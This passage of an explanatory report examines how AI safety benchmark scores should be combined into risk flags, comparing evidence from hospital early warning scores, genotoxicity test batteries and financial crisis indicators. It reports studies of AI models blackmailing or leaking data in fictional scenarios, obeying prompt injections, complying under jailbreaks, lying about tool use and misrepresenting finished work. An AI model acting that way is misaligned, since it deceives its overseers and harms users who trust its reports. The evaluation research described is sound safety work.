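- R-Judge asks a model to decide whether stored records of an agent's actions are unsafe.
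- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the data it reads.
- AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

Only five models have AgentDojo results, which is too few to conclude much. The other three benchmarks share 18 models and rank them very differently.

When the study covered seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64. A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps. Models that looked safer on one benchmark tended to look riskier on the other, which suggested a trade-off. After the study grew to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18. A quarter of these groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as chance alone would produce.

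Even the correlation across 18 models depends on which developers' models are included. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39.

The choice of summary statistic also matters. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so this model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results, even though it flags every harmless record.

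Wang and colleagues used three further tests to see whether the benchmarks predict anything beyond their own scores. The first measures success at ordinary retail tasks. The second measures how often a model blackmails someone or leaks information in fictional scenarios. The third measures the extent to which it complies with forbidden requests under three jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). These tests are proxies for outcomes and don't measure harm in real use.

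The researchers adjusted for general knowledge, which they measured with two question-and-answer benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on knowledge, on each safety benchmark and on each outcome, removed the part of the other two rankings that knowledge predicted, and correlated what was left. With higher scores meaning more risk, the results for the two kinds of misbehaviour were:

| Evaluation | Blackmail or leaking | Compliance under jailbreaks |
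|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records called unsafe) | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72, between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, is clearly different from zero. It comes from 19 models, and resampling the developers gives a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero if both had scored as very safe. Both tests largely measure whether a model helps with a harmful request, so the correlation is good evidence that they agree but weaker evidence that either predicts a different kind of harm.

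With 18 models, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was about 0.62 or more, so the other figures don't show that the remaining evaluations are useless. After the adjustment, none of the three benchmarks had a detectable link with success at the retail tasks, but that result is equally inconclusive.

Results for blackmail also depend heavily on which part of R-Judge one uses. On the 18 shared models, the adjusted correlation between the safety scores is 0.41 if R-Judge's score is the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, but −0.46 if it is the share of unsafe records that the model recognises as unsafe. A developer could therefore read a high score from the same run of R-Judge as a good or a bad sign about blackmail, depending on which share they used.

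The jailbreak results show how a narrow range of scores can lower a correlation. With a single jailbreak, half of the 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them, and the correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. When the researchers averaged three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72.

General capability had no consistent effect. Among the first 21 models, those with more knowledge blackmailed or leaked more often, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.16 after the researchers added 19 models, though the difference could be due to chance. In the original group, knowledge was almost unrelated to compliance under jailbreaks (−0.08). Adjusting for knowledge can therefore raise, lower or barely change a correlation, depending on the outcome and the models.

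### How strongly safety scores go together

An any-threshold rule gains most when evaluations catch different systems, so the correlations between evaluations matter as well as each one's correlation with harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three steps by which 12 commercial models might help someone misuse chemistry or biology: each model's knowledge, its resistance to persuasion over several messages, and the usability of its answers when it complies.

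If resistance is reversed so that higher means riskier, the rank correlations are:

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and weak resistance | −0.56 |
| Knowledge and usable answers | 0.47 |
| Weak resistance and usable answers | −0.33 |

Models with higher knowledge scores tended to have higher resistance scores, so averaging the three scores would often let good resistance offset dangerous knowledge. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3, which have almost identical knowledge scores but resistance scores 30 points apart on a 100-point scale.

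With only 12 models, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the last pair runs from −0.78 to 0.28. None of the three correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Jin and colleagues conclude that the scores are not redundant, which is a weaker claim than independence.

They also found a much stronger correlation, 0.86, between weak resistance and expected harm, which is how often a model complies multiplied by how usable its answers are. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because both measures count an empty reply as safe. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns in the resistance test, probably because a filter outside the model removed the reply. Some of the correlation may therefore be due to a filter that the provider can switch off.

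A single evaluation score can also measure several things at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether HELM Safety measures one general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its five benchmarks seemed suitable, but on three of them the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of items on average. Because nearly every model passed nearly every item, the scores varied too little to correlate with anything.

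The remaining benchmark, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and used statistical models to predict them from the rest. The best model with a single refusal tendency gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of 72%. A model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text gave them 77%.

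Of these three tendencies, direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at 0.603 with contextual requests and 0.451 with direct ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs from the other two because reproducing a text depends mostly on what a model has memorised. But separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions after they removed the copyright items.

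Averaging scores for different tendencies can hide a useful correlation. Suppose the scores for direct requests and copyright requests have equal spread and weight, and a correlation of 0.45 with each other. If the direct score has a correlation of 0.60 with some harm and the copyright score has none, their average has a correlation of only 0.60 / √(2 + 2 × 0.45) = 0.35 with that harm. A developer who looked only at the average would underestimate how strongly the direct score correlates with the harm and give the copyright score more weight than it deserves.

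Stewart and colleagues stress that their data rule out a single tendency but do not show how many tendencies there are. Seven categories based on the subject of the request predicted results about as well as the three above. The result also depends on HELM Safety's two AI judges and on counting a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour after release

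The studies above compare tests with other tests. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers published a comparison with what models did in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, worked in four steps:

1. They took conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
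2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An AI grader checked each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind became the forecast.
4. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the study tracked 20 categories, from sexual content and harassment to lying about tool use. The researchers fixed the forecasts for the main analysis before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

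Real conversations may give more realistic results partly because they don't look like tests. A detector classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. For the traditional evaluations, the rate was at least 98.9%.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Among prohibited kinds of content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing evaluation, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13.

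Three of the existing evaluation's six misses were for extremism, where it scored every model 0% and so predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 directions right and the existing evaluation got 7. When small changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the existing evaluation got 16.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation's GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple prediction that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not overall. They were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much, so they can't use the good result for large changes alone to decide when to trust the forecasts.

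The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web-browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, off by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

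### Why a correlation of 0.91 can coexist with no overall gain

The correlation pools common and rare kinds of misbehaviour. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, their rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, a factor of nearly 150. In half of the categories, the rate changed by a factor of about 1.5 or less from the previous model. A forecast can therefore get a high correlation by predicting much higher rates for common problems than for rare ones, even if it predicts changes between models poorly.

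An invented example with four categories shows how far this can go:

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Actual per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Common 1 | 400 | 200 |
| Common 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Rare 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rare 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every forecast is wrong by a factor of two, and the forecasts get the order wrong within both the common pair and the rare pair. The correlation on a logarithmic scale is still 0.96 because the gap between the pairs is much larger than the errors.

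OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4 suggest the same effect. Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88 on a logarithmic scale, while forecasts that simply assume no change correlate at about 0.87.

The figure of 0.91 also differs from a per-measure correlation because it compares categories as well as releases. A per-measure correlation would take one category, such as harassment, and show whether the models with higher forecasts harassed users more. Only three releases contribute to the 0.91 figure, which is far too few to measure a per-measure correlation reliably.

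The outcome is misbehaviour recorded by an AI grader, such as a reply that contained extremist content or misrepresented finished work. Nobody recorded whether a person was hurt or lost money as a result. Serious but rare events are also hard to forecast with this method, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

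### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so a follow-up by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and an AI judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

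The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use. This figure pools common and rare categories too, but Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category. The average rank correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.57 over 18 categories, and differences in how common the categories are can't inflate this average. It is the closest result here to a per-measure correlation with observed behaviour. Because each category had at most five models, all from one company, the result supports the general approach more than it supports the forecast for any single category.

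Predictions were more accurate with recent ChatGPT conversations than with WildChat. For the three models that both studies cover, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Their WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat did worst on six categories related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting finished work or lying about tools, where its errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. However, this comparison uses raw ratios, which a few rates close to zero can inflate. The average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. It is still plausible that WildChat predicts agents' behaviour poorly, because its conversations are mostly short and involve little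 tool use.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to look for any misbehaviour in the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to look for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.973.

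Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency that also determines how models behave when the stakes are high. If so, an easy test of everyday behaviour would provide some information about rare dangers. Alternatively, common faults, such as invented facts or excessive compliance, may largely determine Petri's overall score. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure general quality, and a model that is usually well behaved but sometimes dangerous could still get a good average from Petri.

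Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the methods on each serious problem separately would help, because the methods should agree much less on individual problems if the second explanation is right. The judge might also favour models from its own company, although an older OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from the models' release dates.

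### Applying both rules to real scores

These studies examine the individual scores that could go into a combined flag, and none compares an any-threshold rule with an average. Wang and colleagues state that they did not test combinations of scores, and Williams and colleagues forecast each category separately.

The scores that Wang and colleagues publish do show how much the choice could matter. The table reverses them so that higher means riskier. Suppose a developer flags a model if any score is at least 0.75, or alternatively if the mean is at least 0.50. Each rule flags four of the 18 models, but they agree on only two:

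| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Mean | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.58 | Both |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 | Both |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | Average only |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Average only |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.47 | Any-threshold only |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.48 | Any-threshold only |

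Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaked information in 85% of its decisions in the fictional scenarios, and only the any-threshold rule flags it. This result rests on one model and one artificial outcome, and slightly different thresholds would change it. The R-Judge column is also a doubtful sign of danger, because it shows how often a model calls harmless records unsafe. A fair comparison would need both rules' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, on many more models and with recorded harm as the outcome. Researchers in medicine and toxicology have been able to make such comparisons.

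## What happened in fields where the rules were checked against outcomes?

Doctors, toxicologists and economists also combine several warning signs into one alarm, and they can check what happened afterwards. In hospitals, a total score usually detects more deteriorating patients than a rule based on single extreme values, at the same false-alarm rate. In toxicology, treating any positive test as a warning catches most cancer-causing chemicals but also flags most harmless ones. In finance, counting warning signs has predicted crises about as well as the best single indicator.

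### How hospitals decide when to call for help

Nurses regularly measure patients' vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, to notice when someone is getting worse. An early warning score assigns points to each sign based on how far it is from normal and adds up the points, so it works like an average. Some hospitals, especially in the US and Australia, instead use an any-threshold rule and call an emergency team when any one sign is extreme.

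The Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. Six signs earn up to 3 points each, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A total of 5 calls for a doctor and a total of 7 for an emergency team. Here are two invented patients whose other signs are normal:

| | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen | Temperature | Pulse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
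| Patient 1 | 26 (3 points) | 97% (0) | 37.0 °C (0) | 80 (0) | 3 |
| Patient 2 | 22 (2 points) | 95% (1) | 38.5 °C (1) | 100 (1) | 5 |

Only Patient 2's total is high enough to call a doctor. No single sign can raise the total that far, because each scores at most 3 points. The College therefore added an override that makes a score of 3 on any one sign enough to call a doctor, so Patient 1 gets one too.

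### What the override adds

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) tested this override in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*. They used 942,887 sets of measurements from 45,678 stays at Portsmouth Hospitals in England. The outcome was death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours.

| Rule | Calls per day | Patients detected per day | Detection rate |
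|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| Total of 5 or more, or any sign scoring 3 | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

A patient counts as detected if the rule would have triggered at least one call to a doctor in the 24 hours before the outcome. The total alone triggers about 74 calls for each patient it detects. The override adds 87 calls a day and detects 0.09 more patients a day, or about one more patient for every 1,000 extra calls.

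The override raises calls by 40%, so the two rows have different numbers of alarms. But Jarvis and colleagues also plotted detection against workload, and found that the rule with the override requires more calls to detect the same number of patients.

When a total of 3 came from one extreme sign, the odds of a bad outcome were only about a quarter of those for a total of 5, yet the College's rule is to call a doctor for both. Points concentrated in one sign may still mean slightly more danger than points spread over several. Among patients with a total of 4, the odds relative to a total of 5 were 0.54 if one sign scored 3 and 0.41 if none did, but that difference could be due to chance.

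The threshold for a single sign therefore seems too low. This fits the earlier formula for how false alarms accumulate, because each of six signs gives a patient who is not in danger another chance to score 3. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that more extreme values could justify a call on their own. A temperature of 35 °C or lower may already do so, since patients with that reading had a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than those with a total score of 5.

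The study may understate the danger of single extreme signs. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one extreme sign probably worried them more than several mild ones. If treatment then prevented a bad outcome, the extreme sign would look less dangerous in the records than it was.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports a similar trade-off for a score designed for frail older patients. Every ten days in a 24-bed ward, adding the single-sign override would detect about one more true event and raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

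### A comparison at matched false-alarm rates

The College's override is added to a total score, so testing it doesn't show how an any-threshold rule performs on its own. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016) compared such rules with NEWS in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*. They applied NEWS and 44 published sets of single-sign criteria to 2,245,778 sets of measurements from Portsmouth, using the same outcomes as before.

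Each set of single-sign criteria has fixed thresholds and so gives one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, while NEWS gives a pair of rates for every possible total. It is therefore possible to match them closely:

| Single-sign criteria | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | NEWS total | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell (restricted) | 2.6% | 32.7% | 7 or more | 2.6% | 44.5% |
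| Cretikos (set 4) | 4.6% | 46.1% | 6 or more | 4.8% | 56.0% |
| Harrison (early) | 28.5% | 71.2% | 3 or more | 26.2% | 85.2% |

The total detects 10 to 14 percentage points more in each row. All 44 sets of criteria fall below the NEWS curve. Some detect more than a NEWS threshold of 7 does, but only by raising more false alarms.

These rates are per set of measurements, and fewer than 1% of sets preceded a bad outcome, so most alarms are false under either rule. At a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, about 14% of NEWS alarms are correct, compared with about 10% of alarms from the restricted Bell criteria.

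An illness often causes small changes in several vital signs before it makes any one of them extreme, and this spread-out pattern favours an average. The comparison may also favour NEWS for reasons specific to these studies. Researchers developed the score's predecessor in Portsmouth, and some of them worked on both studies. Smith and colleagues also left out staff concern, which many single-sign systems accept as a reason to call for help, although they point out that staff using NEWS can call for the same reason.

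### Hospital studies with less clear or opposite results

In an Oslo emergency department, neither the hospital's single-sign rule nor NEWS2, an updated version of NEWS, did well. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in 1,586 patients whom staff had already placed in the two most urgent groups.

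They judged the rules by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a yes-or-no rule with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

AUC = (d + 1 − f) / 2

A useless rule scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. No threshold on NEWS2 reached 0.7 for any outcome, and neither did the single-sign rule:

| Outcome | Single-sign rule | NEWS2 of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.57 | 0.62 |
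| Admission to intensive care | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Intensive treatment in the emergency department | 0.69 | 0.68 |

An AUC of 0.65 means the detection rate was only 30 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Only the difference for death was statistically significant.

The single-sign rule raised fewer alarms, flagging 31% of patients, while the four NEWS2 thresholds flagged between 41% and 68%. For deaths, the published counts allow a rough correction for this difference. A NEWS2 total of 7 or more flagged 112 of the 154 patients who died and 541 survivors, while the single-sign rule flagged 79 of those who died and 418 survivors. If staff had ignored NEWS2 alarms at random until only 418 survivors were flagged, they would still have flagged about 87 of the patients who died. This correction reduces the advantage of NEWS2 from 33 patients to about 8.

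In the Oslo data, the single-sign rule also helped decide which patients saw an emergency team, and one of the outcomes was whether a patient received intensive treatment. The rule may therefore have helped produce the outcome it was supposed to predict.

A study from a veterans' hospital in North Chicago supports using single warning signs rather than a total score. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) examined 182 emergency calls that the hospital's single-sign system triggered. Only 10 of the patients (5.5%) had reached a total of 7 on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), although 122 (67%) then moved to a higher level of care. Of the 58 who went to intensive care, 6 had reached 7.

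This comparison can't show that single signs are better, because every patient in it had already set off the single-sign alarm. It leaves out patients whom NEWS would have flagged but the single-sign system missed, and patients whom neither system flagged. Without them, we can't calculate either rule's detection rate or compare the rules at the same false-alarm rate.

The two systems also measure different signs. Nearly half of the triggering signs, including a general concern about the patient's condition, have no equivalent in NEWS. That could be a good argument for measuring more signs, but it isn't evidence about how to combine them. The researchers gave each triggering sign the most NEWS points it could earn, but they don't describe adding points for milder changes in other signs, which a total score is meant to capture.

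Gazmuri and colleagues also report 0.8 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions, which is below the published range of 1.4 to 11.8 for other veterans' hospitals. The rate is based on three arrests, and many other differences between hospitals could explain why it is lower.

The best evidence for rules that raise an alarm when any one vital sign crosses its threshold comes from maternity wards. Arnolds, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection in obstetric patients*, followed 19,611 patients in Chicago. A rule of this kind, with thresholds designed for pregnancy, had a detection rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. NEWS, which adds up points across vital signs, had a detection rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 8% when the alarm was set at a total of 4 or more.

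The rules did not raise alarms equally often, but the researchers also plotted detection against the share of measurements that raised an alarm. The rules designed for maternity patients did better than NEWS there. Normal vital signs are different in pregnancy, so suitable thresholds may have mattered more than whether a rule added up points. Only 43 patients died or went to intensive care, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

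A machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and age did better still. At a false-alarm rate of about 3%, it detected 41% of cases, compared with 34% for NEWS. However, heart rate alone had a higher AUC for predicting infection (0.79) than the model (0.77) or any of the scores.

### What the hospital evidence means for AI

NEWS has one main purpose, detecting when a patient is getting worse, so the evidence in its favour applies most directly to a group of AI evaluations that all test for one danger, especially if that danger raises several scores slightly. It is a poor guide to combining scores for separate dangers, because a low score for one danger is little evidence about another, whereas normal blood pressure is some reassurance about a patient with a fast pulse.

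The hospital records also contain far more outcomes than AI developers have. In the study by Smith and colleagues, more than 20,000 sets of measurements were followed by a bad outcome within a day. Harm from an AI system may take months to appear, and prediction tends to get worse over longer periods. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 earlier reviews. In emergency departments, NEWS had an AUC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours, but 0.77 for death at any time in hospital.

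Even accurate alarms may not prevent harm. Pospíšil and colleagues found mixed evidence that introducing early warning scores reduces deaths or cardiac arrests. The benefit depends on how staff respond to the alarm, and the same is true of a risk flag for an AI system.

### The test battery for damage to DNA

Chemicals that damage DNA can cause cancer. Testing a chemical on rats and mice takes two years and is expensive, so toxicologists first run a battery of quick tests on cells. The Ames test detects mutations in bacteria, the mouse lymphoma assay detects mutations in mouse cells, and the chromosome aberration and micronucleus tests detect damaged chromosomes in mammalian cells. One positive result is usually enough to prompt further investigation, so the battery works as an any-threshold rule.

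In *Evaluation of the ability of a battery of three in vitro genotoxicity tests*, Kirkland, Aardema and colleagues (2005) compared the results of cell tests with those of rodent cancer studies for more than 700 chemicals. Cancer in rodents was a stand-in for cancer in people.

| Test | Carcinogens detected | Non-carcinogens wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 58.8% | 26.1% |
| Mouse lymphoma | 73.1% | 61.0% |
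| Chromosome aberration | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| Micronucleus | 78.7% | 69.2% |

The battery consisted of the Ames test, the mouse lymphoma assay and one of the two chromosome tests. Of 206 carcinogens given all three tests, 187 (91%) were positive on at least one. But 75% to 95% of non-carcinogens were too, depending on the combination of tests.

The formula for independent tests predicts high false-alarm rates. For the Ames, mouse lymphoma and chromosome aberration tests, it gives 1 − 0.739 × 0.390 × 0.449 = 87%. It also predicts that the three tests together would detect 96% of carcinogens. They actually detected 91%, which suggests that they tend to miss some of the same chemicals.

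The study did not hold false alarms equal across combinations, but its figures allow an approximate comparison. Suppose a laboratory ran only the Ames test, then flagged some of the remaining chemicals at random until its false-alarm rate matched the battery's. At a false-alarm rate of 75% it would detect 86% of carcinogens, and at 95% it would detect 97%. The battery detected 91%, which is between the two, so the extra tests did not clearly do better than random flagging. The comparison is only approximate because the rates come from partly different sets of chemicals.

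A positive result on all three tests is more informative. Kirkland and colleagues calculated that a chemical with three positive results is more than three times as likely to be a carcinogen as a non-carcinogen, and one with three negative results is more than twice as likely to be a non-carcinogen. These figures assume that carcinogens and non-carcinogens are equally common. If only 10% of chemicals are carcinogens, a chemical with three positive results has about a 25% chance of being one.

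Requiring positives on all three tests, however, would miss many carcinogens. If the tests were independent, only 28% of carcinogens (0.588 × 0.731 × 0.656) would be positive on all three, along with 9% of non-carcinogens. Kirkland and colleagues recommend weighing all the evidence, including how a chemical damages DNA and whether it would do so in a living animal.

### Tests that did not complement one another

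Tennant, Margolin and colleagues (1987) had already found little benefit from combining such tests. In *Prediction of Chemical Carcinogenicity in Rodents from in Vitro Genetic Toxicity Assays*, they applied four cell tests to 73 chemicals that had results from two-year animal studies. Each test agreed with the animal results for about 60% of the chemicals. Calling every chemical a carcinogen would have been right just as often, because 44 of the 73 were carcinogens.

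The Ames test detected 45% of the carcinogens and wrongly flagged 14% of the non-carcinogens, while the mouse lymphoma assay detected 70% and wrongly flagged 55%. Although the tests used different cells and looked for different kinds of damage, chemicals that were positive on one test tended to be positive on the others. No combination of tests did substantially better overall than the Ames test alone.

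There is a recent debate about whether the battery needs two tests or three. The European Food Safety Authority's 2011 guidance recommends two, the Ames and micronucleus tests. A third test would look for mutations in mammalian cells, and the case for it is that some chemicals might cause mutations in animals but not in bacteria.

David Kirkland, who led the 2005 study, argues for two. In his slides, *The core in vitro test battery*, he reports how many known harmful substances each battery detects:

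| Substances | Number | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause cancer in rodents | 557 | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| Damage DNA in living animals | 405 | 78.0% | 79.5% |

These rates are lower than the 91% above partly because many of the missed substances had been tested inadequately or had given unclear results. The third test adds 11 carcinogens and 6 other DNA-damaging substances, and Kirkland considers the evidence for all of them questionable or incomplete.

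He also looked for substances that cause mutations in animals but are negative on the Ames test. Published databases listed 26. After checking the original studies, he was left with one convincing case in which the third test would have helped, the cancer drug procarbazine. This is limited support for using two tests, because he found no results from the third test for 11 of the 26, and nobody knows whether it would have caught them.

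The table covers only harmful substances, so it shows how many more of them a third test catches but not how many more false alarms it raises. With the 2005 rates and independent errors, adding the mouse lymphoma assay to the Ames and micronucleus tests would raise the false-alarm rate from 77% to 91%. The third test would wrongly flag 14 more of every 100 harmless chemicals and catch about 2 more of every 100 carcinogens.

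Like this battery, AI evaluations measure something simpler than the harm itself, and passing one test may be linked to passing the others. Test conditions can also be more extreme than real use. Cells in a dish may show damage at doses that nearly kill them, and an AI system may behave badly only after a tester has removed its safeguards. But toxicologists can compare their quick tests with animal studies of hundreds of chemicals, while AI developers have no comparable collection of systems with known outcomes.

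### Warning signs of financial crises

Economists try to predict crises from indicators such as debt and house prices. The signals approach, which Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart helped to develop in the 1990s, gives each indicator a threshold and checks whether a crisis followed within a set period. It often rates an indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / detection rate

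An indicator that detects 60% of crises and raises false alarms 20% of the time has a ratio of 0.33. A ratio of 1 means the indicator signals equally often whether or not a crisis is coming.

Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, examined 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. Several parts of the economy were usually already in trouble, and almost none of the crises followed a single bad shock. An any-threshold rule would detect such crises, but the finding suggests that a rule requiring several signals could avoid some false alarms without missing many crises.

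Kaminsky compared four composite indices that account for how many indicators are signalling, how severe the shocks are, or how reliable each indicator has been. The index that used the indicators' past reliability performed best. One can do this by dividing each signal by the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio, so that an indicator with a ratio of 0.25 counts twice as much as one with a ratio of 0.5. In a test on the 1997 Asian crisis, which was not in the original data, signs of trouble appeared as early as 18 months before the currencies collapsed.

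### The European Union's scoreboard

After the financial crisis of 2008, the European Union introduced a scoreboard to find economies at risk. It began with 11 indicators, each with a threshold. For example, a country gets a red flag if its government debt exceeds 60% of its annual output, or if its house prices rise by more than 6% in a year after adjusting for inflation. The European Commission considers how many flags a country has, but no published cutoff automatically decides its verdict.

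Erhart (2019), in *Exposition, climax, denouement*, tested the scoreboard on the 28 countries that were then members, using data for 2005 to 2016. He compared each indicator with a k-of-n rule that required at least four flags out of 11, and checked whether trouble followed within three years. His measure of usefulness subtracts a penalty for missed crises and false alarms. If both kinds of error count equally, the formula simplifies to:

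usefulness = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

A value of 0.3 then means a gap of 60 percentage points between the two rates, and 0 means that the signal is useless. The results, rounded to one decimal place, were:

| What the rule had to predict | Current account balance alone | At least four flags | Best single indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency or capital-flow crisis | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
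| Government debt crisis | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Banking crisis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sharp fall in asset prices | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Economic downturn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overheating economy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The current account balance, which mainly reflects a country's trade with the rest of the world, did as well on its own as the count of all 11 indicators, but choosing it required hindsight. Erhart lists four earlier studies of the scoreboard that disagree about which indicators are best, probably in part because they define a crisis differently. A count performs reasonably well without anyone having to choose the right indicator beforehand.

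This comparison doesn't hold the false-alarm rate constant. A rule with a 90% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate has the same usefulness (0.3) as a rule with a 60% detection rate and no false alarms. The table also doesn't include an any-threshold rule. Countries had four flags on average in the years around the 2008–2009 crisis, so a rule that required only one would probably have flagged nearly all of them.

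Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2011) give stronger support to combining indicators. In *Macroeconomic Imbalances as Indicators for Debt Crises in Europe*, they tested four proposed sets of indicators and found that a broad composite predicted debt crises best. It was still the best when they weighted all indicators equally, which they did because nobody knows where the next crisis will start. This is compatible with Kaminsky's finding that weighting by past reliability works better, since a composite can be useful with equal weights and still improve with better ones.

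In *The Usefulness of the Scoreboard of the Macroeconomic Imbalances Procedure*, Knedlik (2015) criticises the scoreboard for using nearly the same thresholds for every country. Only two of its 11 indicators have different thresholds for countries inside and outside the euro area. According to Erhart, Knedlik's earlier work found that labour costs gave excellent warnings in Central and Eastern Europe but poor ones in the euro area, while unemployment was useful only in the euro area.

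In both finance and AI, there may be fewer independent cases than the raw count suggests. The European data contain 336 pairs of country and year, but the same worldwide crisis affected many of them. AI systems from one developer, or built on the same underlying model, may likewise share a weakness, so twenty of them can provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated systems. Governments may also act on a warning and prevent the crisis, which makes the warning look false. An AI developer who fixes a flagged system creates the same ambiguity.

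### Where the three fields agree and disagree

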